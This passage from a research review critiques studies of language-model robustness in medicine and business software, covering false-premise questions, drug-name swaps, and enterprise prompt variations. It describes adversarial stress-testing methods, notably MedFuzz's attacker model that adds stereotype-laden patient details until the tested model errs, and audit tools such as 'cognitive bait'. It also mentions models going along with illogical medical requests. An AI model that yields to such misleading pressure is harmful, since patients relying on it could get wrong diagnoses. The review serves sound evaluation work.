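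Some of those changes don't involve a lost fact, because the study grades SimpleQA answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and also counts a switch between the last two as instability. For example, Qwen3 1.7B's usual result across wordings differed from its original result on 21.8% of questions, but it originally got only 1.1% right. Nearly all the changes must have been between answering wrongly and declining to answer.

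Faghih and colleagues treated a correct answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign of hidden knowledge, and tried to recover that knowledge by having models paraphrase the question before answering. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-3.5-turbo's share of correct answers rose by 3.1 percentage points, but its share of wrong answers rose by 28.7 points, so it mostly just guessed more often.

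### Questions that contain a false fact

A question can also contain a corrupted triplet. For example, "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" names the wrong city, and a good answer corrects the mistake. Such questions test whether a model still gives the correct fact when the wording assumes a false one. The corruption is not a meaning-preserving perturbation, since it changes the right response.

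For *KG-FPQ*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built about 178,000 such questions on art, people and places. They first asked each model about the true fact. If it answered "yes", they replaced the correct object with one of six kinds of false object. In the art questions, ten models rejected an average of 69.8% of false objects that were of the right kind and linked to the subject in the graph, such as Liverpool as Lennon's place of death. They rejected 87.9% of unlinked objects of a different kind, such as the Mona Lisa as a place of death.

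Models accepted true facts most often when they were about people, but rejected false facts most often when they were about places. The researchers conclude that greater knowledge of a field doesn't bring greater resistance to false premises. Their screening step weakens that conclusion. It uses only true facts, so a model that always answers "yes" passes the screening and then fails every question about a false fact. Llama 2 13B, by contrast, accepted fewer than half of the true facts but rejected 88% to 99% of the false ones about art.

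Newer models still often fail to challenge false premises. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, used about 13,000 claims from health, science and general knowledge. For each claim, they wrote five requests, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting it. Counting neutral replies as failures, models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% when the request was most insistent. The most insistent requests also tell the model what to write, so some failures may be due to obedience rather than lost knowledge.

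Teaching models to look for false premises can make them reject true ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested this on 300 pairs of true and false premises built from triplets. Without outside sources, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92.3% of the false premises but accepted only 74.0% of the true ones. The much smaller Gemma 4 E4B rejected 98.0% of the false premises and accepted 9.0% of the true ones. A test with only false premises would rank Gemma higher. In a sample of 100 real questions to chatbots, only about 13% contained a false premise. When the researchers weighted their results to match that rate, simply answering the question worked best.

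## Tests built for medicine and business software

SelfPrompt and KGPA drew medical facts from a database, but neither study reports that people checked the rewritten sentences. That check is important in medicine because ordinary synonyms can differ clinically. A thesaurus may offer "severe" for "acute", but to a doctor "acute" describes how suddenly a condition began, and acute bronchitis can be mild. Specialist software also makes mistakes. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used a program called BioSyn to find medical synonyms. BioSyn correctly replaced "fever" with "pyrexia", but it also replaced "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument.

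The same drug can also have two names that look nothing alike. An approved medicine in the United States has a generic name and a brand name, as Lynch explains in *Overview of Generic Medications and Medication Naming*. For example, ibuprofen is a generic name, and Advil is one of its brands.

### Swapping drug names

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, built a test called RABBITS around these pairs. It uses two sets of multiple-choice questions: MedQA, from the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA, from medical entrance exams. The team made the test in four steps:

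1. Take 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a US database of drug names.
2. Remove brand names that are also common words, such as "today" and "perform", then use language models to narrow the list further.
3. Have a physician choose one brand for each remaining generic name, which left 525 pairs.
4. Swap the names in the exam questions, and have two physicians remove any question that became ambiguous or inconsistent.

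The physicians were needed because an earlier round of swaps, taken more directly from the database, contained errors. Some brands were veterinary products, and others were skin creams, which made no sense for a patient receiving the drug through a vein. One swap replaced half of a combination drug and produced "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole". Some drugs, such as insulin and calcium, also occur naturally in the body, so a brand name was wrong wherever the question meant the natural substance.

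The final test has 378 MedQA questions and 348 MedMCQA questions. Nearly all the swaps went from generic to brand, so Gallifant and colleagues report only that direction. Accuracy fell by an average of about 4 points across 23 models, all since superseded. These are some of the results, averaged over the two exams:

| Model | Generic names | Brand names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.6 |
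| Command R+ | 60.9% | 52.9% | −8.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 76.6% | 72.8% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 97.3% | 96.9% | −0.4 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +4.1 |

The abstract reports a consistent drop of 1% to 10%, but two models improved, and Command R+ lost 12.4 points on MedMCQA. The figures for closed models look doubtful because GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o, and its 96.3% on the MedQA questions is far above the 60.2% that *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) cites for the full exam. The 16 open models are safer evidence, and they lost an average of 4.9 points.

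Models could usually match the names when asked directly, and the larger ones got over 97% of the pairs right in a multiple-choice quiz. Gallifant and colleagues conclude that high exam scores may come from memorising rather than reasoning. But a few unknown names could still matter. The MedQA questions contain about two swaps each, so a model that knows 97% of the pairs would meet an unfamiliar name in about 6% of questions. Picking the right match from a list is also easier than recalling it in the middle of a clinical problem. Brand names are also much rarer than generic names in Dolma, a public collection of training text, where the median brand name appears 698 times and the median generic name 136,682 times.

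The evidence on whether memorising questions makes models fragile is mixed. Gallifant and colleagues found text from 99% of MedQA's test questions in Dolma, but from only 34% of MedMCQA's. The average loss was smaller on MedQA (2.4 points) than on MedMCQA (5.4 points), the opposite of what we might expect if memorising made models fragile. However, a model that has memorised a question may recognise it despite a new drug name, which would hide the fragility on MedQA.

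Results from a model with extra medical training support their suspicion somewhat better. With brand names, the base version of Llama 3 8B fell from 60% to 53%, while a version fine-tuned for medicine fell from 85% to 70%. The fine-tuned model still scored higher than the base model, but some of its gain depended on the exam's usual vocabulary.

### MedFuzz: adding misleading details about the patient

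RABBITS changes the same words for every model. In MedFuzz, a second language model, called the attacker, writes new details for each question and keeps trying until the tested model gives a wrong answer. The details concern the patient's background, such as income, occupation or country of origin. Exam writers restrict such details to avoid encouraging stereotypes, but real doctors learn them anyway.

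The attack works as follows:

1. The tested model answers the original question. If it is wrong, the attack does not start.
2. The attacker, GPT-4, receives the question, the right answer, the tested model's written reasoning and its confidence in each option.
3. The attacker plans an edit and adds patient details that favour a wrong option through stereotypes, without giving real medical evidence for it.
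4. The tested model answers the edited question with no memory of earlier versions.
5. If the answer is still right, the attacker analyses why it failed and tries again, up to five times.

In one case, a six-year-old boy has sickle cell disease, and his blood test shows the typical curved cells. The attacker added that his family was poor, used herbal remedies and came from a region where another blood disorder, HbC, was more common. It also added that he had a sibling with a third disorder, alpha-thalassemia. GPT-3.5 changed its answer from sickle cell disease to HbC.

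MedFuzz relies mainly on instructing the attacker not to change the right answer. Ness and colleagues had GPT-4 rank the successful attacks from one run, and the physicians on the team reviewed the top ten and picked four. They checked that the original answer was still correct and that the added details seemed to have caused the error. This review gives little evidence about the thousands of other edits. Even the sickle cell case does not strictly follow the rules, because family history and region of origin are real evidence about inherited disorders and so do more than appeal to prejudice, although the blood test still points to the original answer.

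Ness and colleagues then tested whether the content of each edit mattered, or whether any added text would have done the same. GPT-4 wrote 30 control edits with the same sentence structure and number of words. In the sickle cell case, one control said that the parents were "researchers in a region where malaria is more prevalent". The test compares how far each version moves the model's probability of answering correctly. With p₀ as that probability for the original question, pₐ for the attacked one and pᵢ for control i, the p-value is

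$$p = \frac{\text{number of controls with } |p_i - p_0| \ge |p_a - p_0|}{30}$$

In the sickle cell case, no control moved the probability as far as the attack did, which gives a p-value below 1/30. The paper's other p-values range from 0.1 to 0.63. A common correction for testing four cases requires each p-value to be below 0.0125, and 30 controls are too few to show that.

A low p-value also can't show that the edit was fair. If the attacker adds real evidence for another diagnosis, the right answer changes and the model should change its answer too. Harmless controls would not have the same effect, so the p-value would be low.

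After five attempts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about as well as the average human examinee (76.6%). Some of the drop in the models' scores may have come from repeated questioning, because they ran at a temperature of 1.0, which lets answers vary between runs. A model with a 10% chance of error each time would make at least one mistake in five attempts 41% of the time, even if the edits had no effect. Ness and colleagues don't describe asking the model the unaltered question five more times, which would have measured this.

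### The 2025 audit of MedQA

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, August 2025, revised July 2026) reports a broader automated audit. Its robustness part tested 16 models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median model answered 86% of the MedQA questions correctly. An attacking program then altered 100 questions that each model had got right, using a choice of six tools over up to five rounds.

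| Tool | Change | New right answer? | Judged valid by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces the right option | Yes | Assumed valid |
| Question inversion | "Best" treatment becomes "not best" | Yes | 96% |
| Physiological impossibility | One number becomes impossible, and a new option points this out | Yes | 97% |
| Choice expansion | Similar wrong options bring the total to eight or nine | No | 86% |
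| Narrative distraction | Irrelevant details | No | Assumed valid |
| Cognitive bait | Three sentences favouring a wrong answer | No | No figure for MedQA |

The models failed on a median of 94% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. Pan and colleagues conclude that high scores on fixed tests may reflect superficial memorising.

Three of the six tools change the question's right answer, so the 94% is not a measure of sensitivity to wording. Question inversion was the most damaging, with an average failure rate of 60%. If a question has one best treatment among four, the inverted version has three right answers, and a model that picks only two gets no credit. Pan and colleagues class this tool as a logic puzzle with low plausibility in practice.

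Five rounds also give a model five chances to fail on each question. If each round had a 43% chance of causing an error, independently of the others, 94% of the questions would have caused at least one error by the end. The physicians judged samples of altered questions, not the ones the models got wrong. Invalid questions are probably more common among those the models got wrong, as with AdvGLUE's raw attacks.

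Cognitive bait is the tool most like ordinary clinical pressure. It adds sentences that might say colleagues favour a certain treatment or the patient insists on a certain diagnosis. The paper calls this tool highly effective on MedQA in its results section but ineffective in its discussion section, so its effectiveness is unclear.

In a second test, closer to real use, the team altered 192 open-ended health conversations once each, using only the last two tools in the table and physiological impossibility. Physicians judged 92% to 97% of the altered versions valid. In an average of 76% of cases, the six best models then broke a medical requirement they had met before the alteration. The attacking program chose which requirement to target, so this is the failure rate under deliberate pressure, not the rate a patient would encounter by chance.

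### Clinical wording and lay language

Two studies from 2026 cover smaller changes. In June, Alkaeed altered 100 MedMCQA questions by replacing medical terms or changing sentence structure, and tested five older models on them. The "response rate" for GPT-3.5 fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with replaced terms and to 94.2% with changed sentence structure. The rates for the other models fell similarly.

These figures are weak evidence. Alkaeed defines the response rate as the share of valid responses but calls it accuracy in the conclusion. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have answered 99% of a medical exam correctly. The procedure for changing a question's structure also replaces terms with related ones, so it doesn't test structure alone. Only software checked that the altered questions were equivalent to the originals. Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores can miss a negation or the stage of a disease,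 either of which can change the treatment.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, July 2026) compared two ways that members of the public might word a prompt. One was to replace medical terms with everyday words, using a published vocabulary. The other was to include a false health claim. The researchers matched each question with a claim by word overlap and added a note that evidence did not support the claim.

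The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 Nano on 100 items from each of three datasets. The table shows the average loss across the four models.

| Dataset | Task | False claim | Lay wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Answer a research question from a passage | 5.8 points | 1.5 points |
| MedQA | Answer a clinical exam question | 3.5 points | 2.3 points |
| Vaccine tweets | Label the writer's attitude to COVID-19 vaccines | 12.3 points | 0.5 points |
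| Average | | 7.2 points | 1.4 points |

The false claims did more harm. The average loss ranged from 2.4 points for Llama to 12.4 for Mistral. Zhao and Yang write that the confidence intervals with and without false claims don't overlap, but their table shows overlap for every model except Mistral.

The small loss from lay wording is only partly reassuring. The program could replace only terms in the vocabulary, and it left PubMedQA's passages unchanged. Real patients also leave things out and describe symptoms vaguely, which swapping words does not imitate. In one MedQA case, the program replaced the names of blood tests, which looked harmless, but two models could then no longer connect the question with the answer options.

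### Is a false claim still a change of wording?

A false claim can count as a meaning-preserving perturbation under Romanou and colleagues' definition. For example, a false claim about intensive care placed before a question on lung cancer survival counts because the passage still contains the answer. The claim is only a distraction, much like "and true is true" in AdvGLUE.

The results for the vaccine tweets are harder to interpret. One tweet welcomed good news about a vaccine, and the expected label was "favor". The added claim was "Natural immunity is always better than vaccine-induced immunity". If a model reads the claim as the writer's own view, "neutral" or "against" becomes a reasonable label. This dataset had the largest loss, so some of the 7.2 points may come from confusion about whose opinion the model should judge. Zhao and Yang did not add true or neutral sentences of the same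 length, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the falsehood.

When the user is asking about the false claim itself, the right response does change, as with the false premises in KG-FPQ. *When helpfulness backfires*, a 2025 study that reused the RABBITS drug pairs, found that models often went along with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw. A model could fail to challenge users in this way and still give stable answers when a patient writes "Advil" instead of "ibuprofen".

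It is therefore better to report results for injected falsehoods and rewording separately. Injected falsehoods matter at least as much in medicine, but a developer would fix the two problems differently, and an average score would hide which one a model has.

### ServiceNow's enterprise benchmark

Business software raises some of the same problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose et al., January 2026) presents a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow with four tasks: summarising a support case, summarising a support chat, answering a question from documents, and extracting details into set fields. GPT-4.1 generated the material from 420 computing problems, such as a faulty access policy.

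For each pair of outputs, one from the original prompt and one from the altered prompt, a judge (also GPT-4.1) decides whether the content differs. If it does, the benchmark checks whether the quality differs too, for instance in completeness or faithfulness to the source. The score is

$$\text{score} = 1 - (\text{share with changed content}) \times (\text{share of those with changed quality})$$

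If 50 of 100 pairs differ in content and 15 of those 50 also differ in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. Only the pairs that differ in both lower the score. The team also ran each unaltered prompt twice, and the average score was 94.3 out of 100, so about 6% of outputs changed without any perturbation.

| Group | What changes | Average score | Drop from the unaltered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
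| Positional | Order of instructions, documents or list items | 76.3 | 18.0 |
| Multilingual | Prompt and reply in another language | 79.2 | 15.1 |
| Cross-lingual | Material in one language, reply in another | 82.1 | 12.3 |
| Format | Reply in JSON, XML, YAML, HTML or Markdown | 84.0 | 10.3 |
| General | Spelling, spacing, punctuation, tone, paraphrase | 85.5 | 8.8 |

Of the 11 models, GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score (91.0) and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest (69.5). Llama also had the largest single drop, from 92.8 with unaltered prompts to 53.4 on cross-lingual tasks. Model size did not reliably predict scores. Ministral 3 8B scored 89.4, slightly above the far larger GPT OSS 120B.

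Positional changes have the largest average drop in the table, but two models with highly variable scores make that lead less certain. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the positional score was 20.9 points for GPT OSS 120B and 18.9 points for GPT OSS 20B. Without those two models, the average drop is 16.8 points for positional changes and 16.5 for multilingual ones.

Bogavelli and colleagues describe the largest drop as a loss of up to 40 points in performance, but the score falls when output improves as well as when it gets worse. A model whose summaries became more complete in JSON would lose points. Penalizing both makes sense for a company that wants predictable output, but the score doesn't show how much worse the output became.

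Another weakness of the language results is that a language model translated the cases and chats, and nobody checked those translations. Language experts did check the translated prompt templates. If a translation drops a detail from a support case, the summary will omit it too, and the benchmark will count the omission as the tested model's error.

The format results may be the most useful to developers. Ministral 3 8B scored 96.3 on Markdown but 58.0 on YAML, and Gemma 3 12B produced no valid XML. A general benchmark would not reveal these weaknesses, and a company can run the same check on its own format in an afternoon.

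### Relevance, comparability and the cost of checking

These tests use prompt changes that general benchmarks leave out, and each is closer to some real use than a random synonym swap. Their scores can't be compared because the tests use different tasks, attacks and definitions of failure. In two of them, not every model was given the same questions.

| Study | Same altered items for every model? | Who checked the changes? |
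|---|---|---|
| Gallifant and colleagues | Yes | Two physicians, whole test |
| Ness and colleagues | No | Physicians, a few chosen cases |
| Pan and colleagues | No | Two physicians, samples |
| Alkaeed | Unclear | Software |
| Zhao and Yang | Yes | No human check reported |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | Yes | Language experts, prompt templates only |

Pan and colleagues put the cost of running adaptive attacks on 100 MedQA questions at $8 to $12. Most of the effort goes into checking whether the altered questions are sound. If two physicians each spent two minutes per question, checking the 726 questions in RABBITS would take about 48 hours of their combined time, and every later model could use the same set. Checking one altered version of each question in Pan and colleagues' audit, which used 100 questions for each of 16 models, would take about 107 hours, and each new model would add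 almost 7 more.

Physicians could save time by reading only the altered questions that made a model fail, which are also the ones most likely to be invalid. Researchers could then use the valid ones as a fixed test for every model, as AdvGLUE did with its sentences. However, a fixed test can leak into training data. Gallifant and colleagues keep their full dataset private for that reason, while Pan and colleagues generate new questions on every run and accept that each set will contain some errors.
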